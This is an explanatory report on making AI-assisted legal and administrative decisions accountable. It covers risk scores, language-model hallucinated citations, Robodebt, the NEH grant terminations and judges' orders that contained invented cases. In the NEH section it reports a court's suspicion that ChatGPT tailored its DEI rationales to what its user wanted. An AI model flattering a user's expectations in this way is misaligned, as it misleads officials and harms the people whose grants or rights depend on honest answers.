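# Using AI outputs in legal and policy decisions: how to make the facts and reasoning behind them accountable

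## What must be shown when AI helps an official or a court decide?

Decision support is any system whose output informs a decision for which a person or public body remains responsible. Courts use such systems to find case law and to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. Welfare agencies use them to compare records and calculate payments, and policy staff use them to summarise evidence and draft advice. Whether the system is artificial intelligence (AI) or ordinary software, the judge or official who signs the decision is responsible for it, and in many settings the law requires them to give reasons. They need to be able to explain what the decision was based on if someone who loses a case or a benefit asks.

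### Rules, scores and language models

The oldest kind of decision support uses fixed rules. Programmers turn a statute or policy into instructions, such as "if fortnightly income exceeds the limit, reduce the payment", and a computer applies them to every case. The same input gives the same output, and anyone who has the rules and the input can repeat the calculation by hand. When the result is wrong, either the data were wrong or the rule misstated the law.

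A statistical score, by contrast, uses records of earlier cases to estimate how likely an event is. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on such scores in criminal courts, where the best-known American examples are COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). These tools use facts such as age, charges and criminal history to predict rearrest, a new conviction or failure to appear in court. The PSA combines nine weighted factors. Its designers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard way of fitting probabilities to past data, and then rounded them to whole numbers.

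A predictive model's raw output is a probability, say 35%, and somebody has to choose the point at which a probability counts as "high risk". Lowering that threshold catches more of the people who would reoffend, but also labels more people dangerous who would not. Data cannot settle where to set it, because the choice depends on which mistake is worse. The words "high risk" on a court file therefore combine a prediction with a policy decision. The predictions are moderately good. In studies of six pretrial tools, a common measure of how well a score separates people who reoffend from those who don't ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score can rank people well and still overstate everyone's risk, so it also needs to be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the people given a 10% risk go on to reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that very few validation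 studies report calibration.

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that actually follow. Further training makes it more likely to produce answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. When a user asks a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete, even if it is a ten-page memo.

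The same procedure can produce a citation to a source that does not exist. Legal citations follow a strict pattern of two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page and a year. A model trained on many thousands of them can generate a new string that fits the pattern perfectly. For a famous case, the most likely continuation is usually the correct one because the training text repeats it so often. On an obscure point, there may be no often-repeated citation, but the model still generates a name and numbers, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the case is real. A false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

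The main remedy for fabrication is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and places the best matches in the model's input beside the question, and the model answers from them. This reduces fabrication when the search finds relevant material, but de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, argues that errors persist in a different form, with the system citing real documents that are out of date or out of context. Search of this kind typically ranks passages by how closely their meaning resembles the query, which doesn't show whether a provision was in force on a given day. Amending statutes usually print only the new wording, so anyone who wants the law as it stood three years ago has to work through a chain of amendments.

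Retrieved passages can also lose the context they need. One item in article 150 of Brazil's constitution reads, in effect, "religious entities and temples of any cult". On its own, it names a class of bodies but no legal consequence for them. The clauses above it contain the prohibition that protects these bodies and identify the public authorities it binds, but a search for similar passages may miss those clauses. De Martim's argument is based on the structure of legal texts and doesn't include a count of how often these errors happen, though other researchers have measured substantial error rates in commercial legal tools that use retrieval.

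### How much judges use these tools

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of how US federal judges use AI. In December 2025, a short questionnaire was emailed to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 serving bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. More than 60% of these judges had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work (38.4% never had), but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. They favoured products built for lawyers, such as Westlaw's AI research tools, over general chatbots. The most common use was legal research, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Five judges out of 110 said they used AI to inform decisions, and two said they used it to make them.

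The survey's 22.3% response rate limits the conclusions it can support. The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and it covers only random sampling error. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, or judges who use it quietly may have been less likely to, and the researchers cannot tell which. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to support conclusions about appeals courts. The answers also varied with the wording of the question. When a later question asked what judges used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using one of the listed tools. It is safe to say that around half of federal judges used AI occasionally in late 2025, but the figures are now a year old.

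Judges also reported that their staff used AI somewhat more than they did, and several did not know what their clerks did with it. One judge described a clerk who finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI's memo were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified, so the risk of fabrication extends to the facts as well as the law.

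Most reported uses of AI come early in the work, in finding the law and reading the papers. An error at that stage becomes a premise of the decision, so a judge will go wrong even if the reasoning that follows is sound.

### The grounds of a decision

Suppose a tribunal rejects an appeal because it arrived late. To defend that decision the tribunal has to be able to show four things:

- the facts, and the primary sources that establish them;
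- the rule it applied;
- the step from the facts to the conclusion;
- how sure it claims to be.

The facts here are two dates. The letter refusing the claim is dated 3 March, and the registry's stamp on the appeal is dated 20 April. The letter and the stamp are primary sources, the original items that settle the point, but a summary of the file is not, whether a clerk or a language model wrote it. A statement is traceable if a reader can follow it back to the exact passage or record it rests on, in this case from the summary to the stamp. The reader then has to check whether the source supports the statement, which means that a fair reading of the source confirms it. A perfectly traceable footnote can still lead to a genuine letter that gives a different date.

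People and software can both do this checking, and both make mistakes. Recall is the share of real errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. If a draft contains ten bad citations and a checker raises eight warnings, six of them correct, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%, which leaves four bad citations in the draft.

The rule in the example is a 28-day limit, in the version in force that March. The two dates are 48 days apart, but concluding that the limit was missed assumes that time ran from the date on the letter. If the regulations count from the day the letter arrived, and the agency sent it to an old address, the conclusion does not follow even though the dates and the rule are right. The tribunal can be certain of the stamp and much less certain of the delivery, so its decision should not treat both as settled.

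The philosopher Stephen Toulmin made an earlier version of this division in his analysis of argument, which *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) applies to official records. For Toulmin, a claim rests on data, and a warrant justifies the step from the data to the claim. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier limits the claim, and rebuttals are the conditions under which the claim fails. In the late appeal, the 28-day rule is the warrant, and late delivery is a possible rebuttal. Toulmin's scheme is useful here because it requires support for the step from data to claim, separate from the support for the data.

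A decision record is whatever an organisation keeps so that others can later reconstruct, check and challenge a decision. It often contains the evidence and the outcome but not the reasoning that connects them. Brandes examined 25 published statements of reasons, which European Union law requires online platforms to give when they restrict content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The proportion is rough, because the sample is tiny and a language model coded the statements with only the author checking its work. The omissions are still revealing, since these documents exist to state reasons.

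### Explanation and justification

Someone who asks "why did you decide this?" may want an explanation or a justification. An explanation describes how an output actually came about, while a justification gives reasons that make a decision acceptable under the facts and the rules that govern it. Brandes takes the distinction from earlier research on algorithmic decisions and finds a parallel in English legal scholarship, which separates how a public body reached a decision from why it did.

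Explaining how an AI system produced its output is different from justifying the decision in law, and an official can do one without the other. An explanation of a risk score might list how much a defendant's age and earlier missed court dates contributed to the total. Even if complete and accurate, it would not show that the law permits detaining this defendant. An official might also accept a machine's recommendation unread and afterwards write sound legal reasons for it. A court might even accept those reasons, though they would misdescribe how the decision was made. This is a realistic worry because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, and an official affected by it may sincerely believe that the judgment was their own.

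Language models make it harder to tell a justification for an answer from an account of how the answer was reached. When asked for its reasons, a model generates fluent prose that reads like such an account. The reasoning it writes down is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the answer. Unfaithful reasoning may still contain a good legal argument, which a judge can test against the sources and adopt, but the judge should not treat it as evidence of how the model works.

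### A traceable figure and a debt that did not exist

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used fixed rules rather than AI in the modern sense to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It went wrong in how it drew conclusions from facts.

Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a reprint of the overview by the Royal Commission (a formal public inquiry) that investigated the scheme, describes the procedure. The welfare department took each recipient's employer-reported income from the tax office and compared it with what the recipient had declared. If the two differed, it told the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, could not account for the gap or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights of the period. It then treated the recipient as overpaid in any fortnight where the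 average exceeded the permitted income, and raised a debt.

Suppose a person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no other income. The person declares all of this correctly. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year.

| | Each of 13 fortnights in work | Each of 13 fortnights on benefit | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
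| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

The annual total is the same in both rows. But in the benefit fortnights, the system now counts A$1,000 where the person declared nothing, and if that is above the permitted amount, it raises a debt the person does not owe.

Anyone could trace the A$26,000 to a tax record that supports it. The Social Security Act was also clear that entitlement depended on a recipient's actual income in each fortnight. The scheme connected the figure to the rule by assuming that the person earned the money evenly. That assumption holds for someone on a steady wage all year. It would also have done no harm here if the system had averaged over only the 13 fortnights in work, but employers did not have to state the period more precisely than the financial year. The scheme issued demands for payment without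 indicating any uncertainty about this, and could add a 10% penalty.

Before Robodebt, officers made inquiries when the two sets of records didn't match. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, checking with the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for detailed pay records. Under the new scheme, the department could treat the mismatch itself as proof, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to disprove the figures, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of the people the online system had processed.

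In 2019 the Federal Court made orders, with the government's consent, in a case brought by a recipient named Amato. According to the orders, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*, there was "no probative material before the decision-maker" to support the assumption of even earnings. Murphy (2021), the judge who approved the settlement of a later class action, declared in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that such debts were invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. Murphy wrote that senior officials should have seen the problem, because many people on benefits work casually or intermittently. The government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and had recovered about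 A$751 million. Compensation is still under way. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description quoted at the opening of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). The department that issued the debt notices did not explain in them how it had calculated the sums. "We divided your annual pay by 26" would have fully explained the calculation without justifying it, and would have let a casual worker see the mistake at once. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments automating decisions explain the process in plain language, offer a clear path to review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts.

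## What reasons does the law require?

Robodebt notices did not mention the averaging, so the people who received them could not tell what to dispute. One purpose of the legal duty to give reasons is to let people contest a decision. Another is to allow review, since a court can test a decision properly only if it knows which facts and which rule the official relied on. Lawyers also expect the duty to make officials decide more carefully, because someone who has to write out why a claim fails may notice that it should succeed.

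The scholar Mark Bovens, whom Brandes quotes, defines accountability in similar terms. An official has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the official may face consequences.

A language model may write a fuller and clearer letter than a hurried official would, which helps the person who receives it. But it also removes most of the effort of writing, and that effort disciplined the official's thinking. Officials have long used stock paragraphs to save time, but readers can usually recognise them. A model's reasons mention the claimant's name, dates and circumstances, so they read as though somebody had thought about the file, even if nobody has.

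### The grounds an agency gave at the time

Under American federal law, courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency relied on at the time. The U.S. Supreme Court set out this rule in *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had refused to let a company's managers profit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The SEC relied on principles of equity, the judge-made law of fair dealing, but the Court found that those principles did not support its order. The SEC might have justified the same order with findings of its own, but it had made none, so the Court did not uphold the order.

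When the case returned in 1947, Justice Frank Murphy wrote that the SEC had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time the Court upheld the order. *Chenery* therefore entitles people to a decision that rests on its stated grounds, but not necessarily to a different outcome.

Courts are more lenient with legislatures and with each other than with agencies. The Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeals court may affirm a trial judge who reached the right result for the wrong reason. Kevin Stack draws this contrast in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* and argues that the stricter rule for agencies reflects more than distrust of their lawyers. So a judge's order that cites an invented precedent may survive on appeal if real law supports the result, but an agency that rested its decision on the same precedent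 would ordinarily have to decide again.

As Brandes summarises it, the Supreme Court restated in 2020 that an agency may later elaborate on the reason it originally gave for a decision but may not add new ones. The Court explained that this rule makes agencies accountable and spares everyone else from having to respond to reasons that keep changing. If an agency is sued and then asks a language model or its lawyers for a more thorough justification, the new text, however good, can only elaborate on the reason the agency originally gave.

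After *Chenery* established which reasons count, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) addressed how good those reasons must be. The federal road safety agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. It expected most manufacturers to choose belts that people could detach and leave detached, but it never considered simply requiring airbags. The U.S. Supreme Court held the change "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for unreasoned agency action, because the agency had not given an adequate basis and explanation for it.

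*The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) traces the underlying duty back more than a century and quotes *State Farm*'s demanding version, which requires an agency to examine the relevant data and show "a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". That connection would have been hard to show for Robodebt's averaging.

Neither ruling restricts who may draft the reasons, and agency heads have always signed text their staff wrote. A chatbot's draft is not obviously worse if somebody with authority examined the data and adopted the reasoning as their own. If nobody did, the agency has failed the first half of the *State Farm* test even if the text is sensible, and a court reading only the text may not be able to tell.

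### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants at once, on internal grounds that came largely from a chatbot. The NEH, a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and public programmes, awards grants after expert review. An official with about twenty years there could recall only "a couple" of earlier terminations, where the recipient had broken the grant's terms. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) ruled on the 2025 terminations in May 2026.

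The process began with executive orders against programmes concerned with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff rated existing grants' connection to those subjects as high, medium, low or none. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending, then took over the review. Neither had any experience of government or of managing grants.

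Fox went through the grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable", looking for more to cancel. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description with a standard prompt that began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know what ChatGPT took it to mean. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. The answers went into a spreadsheet as the "DEI Rationale" for each grant.

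Some of the results were absurd. ChatGPT linked an edition of surviving Roman legislation to DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also flagged a museum of ornamental metalwork and recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. The court suspected that the model had tailored its answers to what Fox was looking for, but nobody tested this by rerunning the prompt in a neutral form. A simpler explanation is the prompt's wording, since almost any humanities project relates to diversity "at all" if the term has no definition.

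When NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the lists, no one told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales. In an email to Fox, he objected that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if its rationale showed no DEI component, but he conceded that the decision was DOGE's. DOGE rejected his recommendation. The court counted 1,057 grants that ended solely because this process had connected them with DEI.

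The recipients saw none of these rationales. DOGE staff had typed McDonald's name on the termination letters. In one version, recipients read that their grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that it materially failed to comply with its terms, and that NEH was redirecting money towards the President's agenda. Nobody had found that individual recipients had broken their terms. A scholar contesting the decision would have prepared evidence of compliance, even though the actual ground was a sentence in a spreadsheet.

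The lawsuit slowly brought that spreadsheet to light. The government first produced 27 documents as its administrative record, the material that decision-makers considered and that a court reviews. None of them mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. In *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (December 2025), Judge Colleen McMahon found that this record was "far from complete" and that the government had not reviewed the relevant files in good faith. Relying on *State Farm*, the court ordered the government to complete the record, because it could not judge whether the agency had examined the relevant data without knowing what anyone had looked at or who had applied which criteria. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. An agency that uses a chatbot to select cases should therefore expect the prompts and answers to form part of its record.

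The government also argued that if the classifications discriminated between viewpoints, ChatGPT was responsible. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York answered, "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale.

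The court clearly held that the government is responsible for reasons written by a chatbot once it adopts them, but it did not hold that such reasons are inadequate as reasons. It found that DOGE had no statutory power to terminate the grants, and that the terminations violated constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment. It did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute through which courts apply the *State Farm* test, because recent Supreme Court orders had put its jurisdiction over such claims in doubt. The free-speech ruling did not depend on the poor quality of the rationales, since the court said that singling out disfavoured ideas was unlawful whether or not the classifications were coherent.

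The judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, told its members that the government appealed on 6 July 2026 and must comply during the appeal.

### Secret scores and due process

Discovery could expose the NEH rationales because they were written in English. A commercial risk score is harder to examine because the vendor may treat the formula as a trade secret. American challenges to such scores usually rely on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure when government takes away someone's liberty or property. Courts reached different results in two rulings a year apart.

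In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a prison sentence imposed by a trial judge who had seen a COMPAS risk score. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. The company that made COMPAS would not disclose how the tool weighted its factors, so Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of information used to sentence him.

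The court rejected the challenge. Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and the public records that went into the score, and the trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. But the court ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must identify other factors that independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must also carry warnings for judges, including that the weights are secret, that the score is based on group data, and that some studies have raised concerns about how such tools classify minority offenders.

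In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the school district used low scores from a statistical system as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. The system, bought from a vendor, estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The vendor kept its software secret, and the district did not check the calculations. The district conceded that errors could come from data-entry mistakes, faults in the code, or anything in between. The federal court refused to rule for the district before trial on the teachers' due process claim, because the teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were right. The court did not order the vendor to reveal its secrets. If the district could not use a secret formula fairly, the remedy was to stop using it for these decisions. The parties settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based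 on such scores as long as they remained unverifiable.

The cases differ in how much the decision rested on the score. In Houston a low score was itself a ground for losing a job, whereas the Wisconsin court accepted that the score had only accompanied other reasons. Access to information doesn't fully explain the difference, because although Loomis could check what went into his score, he couldn't repeat the calculation, and neither could the teachers.

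*Loomis* therefore depends on a judge's own account of how much a score influenced them, and automation bias gives some reason to doubt such accounts. Still, *Loomis* is a state supreme court's final decision, while the Houston ruling is one trial court's view at a preliminary stage, and neither settles the law for the rest of the country.

### The European right to an explanation

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights place a general duty on the EU's own institutions to state reasons. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, requires them to set out their reasoning clearly and unequivocally. Brandes notes that a missing or inadequate statement of reasons is a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. National authorities' duties to give reasons come mostly from national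 law.

EU data protection law adds rights specific to automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for example where a statute permits such decisions with safeguards. Article 15 entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

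Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on how the output affects the result, so a human step at the end does not automatically exempt it. In a case decided by the Court of Justice in 2023, a bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would get no explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency claimed not to have decided anything.

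*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the person is entitled to an account of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form that lets them understand which of their personal data the system used and how. Neither a formula nor a technical description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

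The Court's standard works well for exposing wrong data, but less well for exposing a bad rule. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have passed if the system had not counted two unpaid bills from 2022. She now knows what to check, and if she paid those bills, she can prove it. But the lender has only explained the refusal, not justified it, because it has not shown why two old bills should outweigh five years of regular income.

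On trade secrets, the Court took a middle course that neither American case took. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Under this system, an independent authority or court could have examined the code in the Houston case, even though a teacher might not have seen it.

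The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for deciding eligibility for public benefits and tools meant to help judges research and apply the law. Three of the duties bear on reasons:

- High-risk systems have to log events automatically, and organisations that use them generally have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
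- Their design has to let the people overseeing them interpret an output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the result.
- Under Article 86, a person whom certain decisions significantly harm can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

A log of this kind records what the system did and when, but not how the official assessed the output. It can therefore support an account of the decision, but it isn't one itself. Article 86 comes closer to requiring such an account, because it covers the main elements of the decision as well as the system's role in it. It also applies to decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, which makes it broader than Article 22 of the GDPR.

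The Act's high-risk duties in these fields were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Anyone relying on them needs to check the date in the current text first.

### An official who copies a chatbot's letter

A benefits official might paste a claimant's file into a general chatbot, ask for a refusal letter, skim it and send it under their own name. Critics of the European rules can fairly object that the new rights were designed for scoring systems and do little to help this claimant.

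The objection is right that Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act may have little effect here. Article 22 may not apply, because a person read and signed the letter. The SCHUFA ruling weakens that defence, since an official who copies a draft word for word could be said to draw strongly on it. But SCHUFA concerned a probability that one company sold to another, and the Court did not decide whether the same reasoning covers a drafted letter. The AI Act classifies systems mainly by the purpose their provider intends, and makers of general chatbots don't usually sell them for deciding benefit claims. An agency that uses a chatbot for that purpose may take on the provider's duties, but anyone who could enforce them is unlikely to learn of one official's private habit.

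The older duties fill much of the gap because they apply to the decision regardless of the tool. If the letter rejects the claim because of savings that appear nowhere in the file, the finding has no evidence behind it, whether the official or the model invented them. In the United States, *State Farm* requires a connection between the facts and the choice. Brandes points out that in Australia, where an Act requires written reasons, the official has to say what they decided on each important factual question and which evidence they relied on. Someone who copied a letter without opening the file would find that hard to do. German administrative law likewise requires a written decision to state the main factual and legal grounds for it.

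The duty of justification also covers the law that the letter cites. De Martim derives from it a requirement that legal search tools show, for each provision they return, the chain of official acts that makes it valid. With that chain, an official can explain why the rule applied on the date of the claim. If a chatbot gives only a citation, the official has to find this out separately or skip the step.

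The older duties also have gaps. English common law has never recognised a general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, although many statutes impose one and courts often require reasons as a matter of fairness. German law lets an authority omit reasons from decisions it issues with automatic equipment if the circumstances don't call for them. That exception dates from an era of printed tax and fee notices and would not suit individual refusals written by a language model.

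Detecting a copied letter is the harder problem. If the letter happens to match the file, it will satisfy most courts. American judges, for example, normally presume that an agency's record is complete and do not question officials about how they reached their conclusions. The NEH plaintiffs overcame that presumption with a lawsuit, a judge who had lost patience with the government's record, and sworn testimony from the people involved. A claimant disputing a few weeks of benefits will rarely have any of these.

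Jennifer Cobbe, a legal scholar whose work on English law Brandes discusses, warns that public bodies may justify decisions after the fact. She suggests that the law may need a way for the named decision-maker to show that they did not simply adopt a system's output. For the refusal letter, the official would need to have made a record before sending it, such as a note of which documents they read and what they changed in the draft.

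## How did invented case law get into judges' orders?

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued orders containing errors from AI tools. Nobody in their chambers (a judge's office of clerks and interns) caught the errors in time, even though a court order should be easier to check than a benefits letter, since it is usually public and cites its authorities. Both judges later explained in letters what had happened.

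Lawyers had been making the same mistake for two years. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023, lawyers suing an airline cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) cites a ruling from eight days earlier, in which the court guessed that AI had produced the fake citations of a litigant without a lawyer. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher, has since built a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material.

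### An intern, ChatGPT and a securities ruling

Shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company, accused its directors and officers of misleading investors while the company sought approval of a treatment for catheter-related infections. The defendants asked Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, to dismiss the case, and he refused in an opinion issued on 30 June 2025.

Senator Grassley (2025), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, later listed the errors in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that do not appear in the sources it cited, including that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also attributed quotations to earlier decisions that did not contain them, and said judges had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. The invented statements were probably the most serious error, since the dispute was about what the company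 had told investors. The earlier decisions were apparently real, so checking only whether each case existed would have found nothing wrong.

Charlotin told The Washington Times (2025) that lawyers in a different case were the first to notice the errors, when they wanted to cite the opinion as a precedent. On 22 July, CorMedix's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, sent the court a letter setting out the errors. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the company did not ask Neals to reconsider the result. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that the letter did not mention AI. Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July, with a short order stating that the court had entered it in error. A new opinion on 19 August reached the same result.

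In October, after Grassley had asked for an explanation, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone, against the rules of both the chambers and the law school. Drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results the clerks verify. This early draft skipped the review and went onto the docket, the court's public file, by mistake. Neals did not explain how that happened.

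Grassley had also complained that the August opinion did not mention the first one. Neals pointed to a footnote, which records that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrew it. The footnote is accurate, but it leaves out ChatGPT and the false quotations, so someone who reads only the final opinion will not learn what was wrong with the draft.

Neals then put the chambers' spoken ban on AI research and drafting into writing and strengthened the layered review. The ban offers limited protection by itself. The intern had already broken the spoken ban and a law school policy, and someone willing to hide chatbot use can also hide it under a written ban, so the review has to catch what the ban doesn't prevent.

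### A clerk, Perplexity and four absent witnesses

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked a state law against DEI programmes until the court could hear the dispute more fully. As Grassley (2025) set out in a second letter, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the statute and made factual claims that the record did not support. It also referred to declarations, a form of written testimony, from four people who appear nowhere in the case.

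The state's lawyers raised the errors in a motion on 22 July, and the other side did not object. Wingate granted the motion the next day with the note "NO FURTHER WRITTEN ORDER SHALL FOLLOW", replaced the order and took the original off the public docket. When the state asked him to restore the original and explain the errors, he refused, called the mistakes "clerical" and wrote that no further explanation was warranted. The public could still read the original because the state had attached a copy to its motion. Grassley contrasted this with another of Wingate's cases, in which a magistrate judge required a lawyer to explain under oath how non-existent authorities had got into a brief.

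Wingate (2025) explained in October that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, an early draft went out without the usual review. Wingate had used "clerical" to mean a failure to confirm information, rather than an error in the legal reasoning or the result. That distinction is hard to accept for the declarations, because a judge relies on evidence to grant a restraining order, and testimony from people who are not in the case is not evidence.

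In Wingate's chambers, a second law clerk must now review every draft independently before the judge sees it, and staff must print each cited case from the Westlaw database and attach it to the final draft. To print a case, somebody has to find it, and the judge then has its real text. The printing rule would have helped Neals more than Wingate, because printed cases would not have exposed the errors Grassley listed in Wingate's Mississippi order, which concerned parties, a statute and testimony. The second clerk could catch such errors, but only by comparing the draft with the case file.

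### Fake cases supplied by a party

A judge whose chambers never use AI can still issue an order that relies on fake cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a wife asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that she should not have been notified by publication, typically a notice in a newspaper. The trial court refused, and on 30 June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals wrote that it had done so "using an order that relied upon non-existent case law" (Watkins, 2025).

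Freed (2025), in *Georgia Court Confronts Lawyer's Apparent Use of AI*, reports that the husband's lawyer cited fictitious decisions in opposing the wife's request and that two of them ended up in the trial court's order. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025), a lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in many state courts. The judge may therefore not have chosen the fake cases. When a judge signs an order that a lawyer drafted, any invented case in the draft becomes part of the ruling unless someone catches it first.

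On appeal, the husband's lawyer cited more fake cases, including some that supposedly entitled a party to recover legal fees. Legal AI Governance notes that the appeals court imposed a penalty of $2,500, the most its rules allowed. The court also cancelled the trial court's order and sent the case back for a new hearing.

Georgia's Supreme Court cancelled another trial court order in May 2026, in *Payne v. State*. Charlotin lists two fabricated and two misrepresented cases and says both a prosecutor and the judge used AI. The sanctions included a six-month suspension from appearing before the Supreme Court.

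In England, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) has twice put invented cases before the High Court, first in extradition proceedings. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that two fake cases appeared in the CPS's grounds for opposing an appeal, and that a junior barrister then carried them into another document. The court had the fake cases before it when it considered whether to let the appeals proceed, and nobody noticed. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that they were discovered before the full hearing, so they did not affect the judgment.

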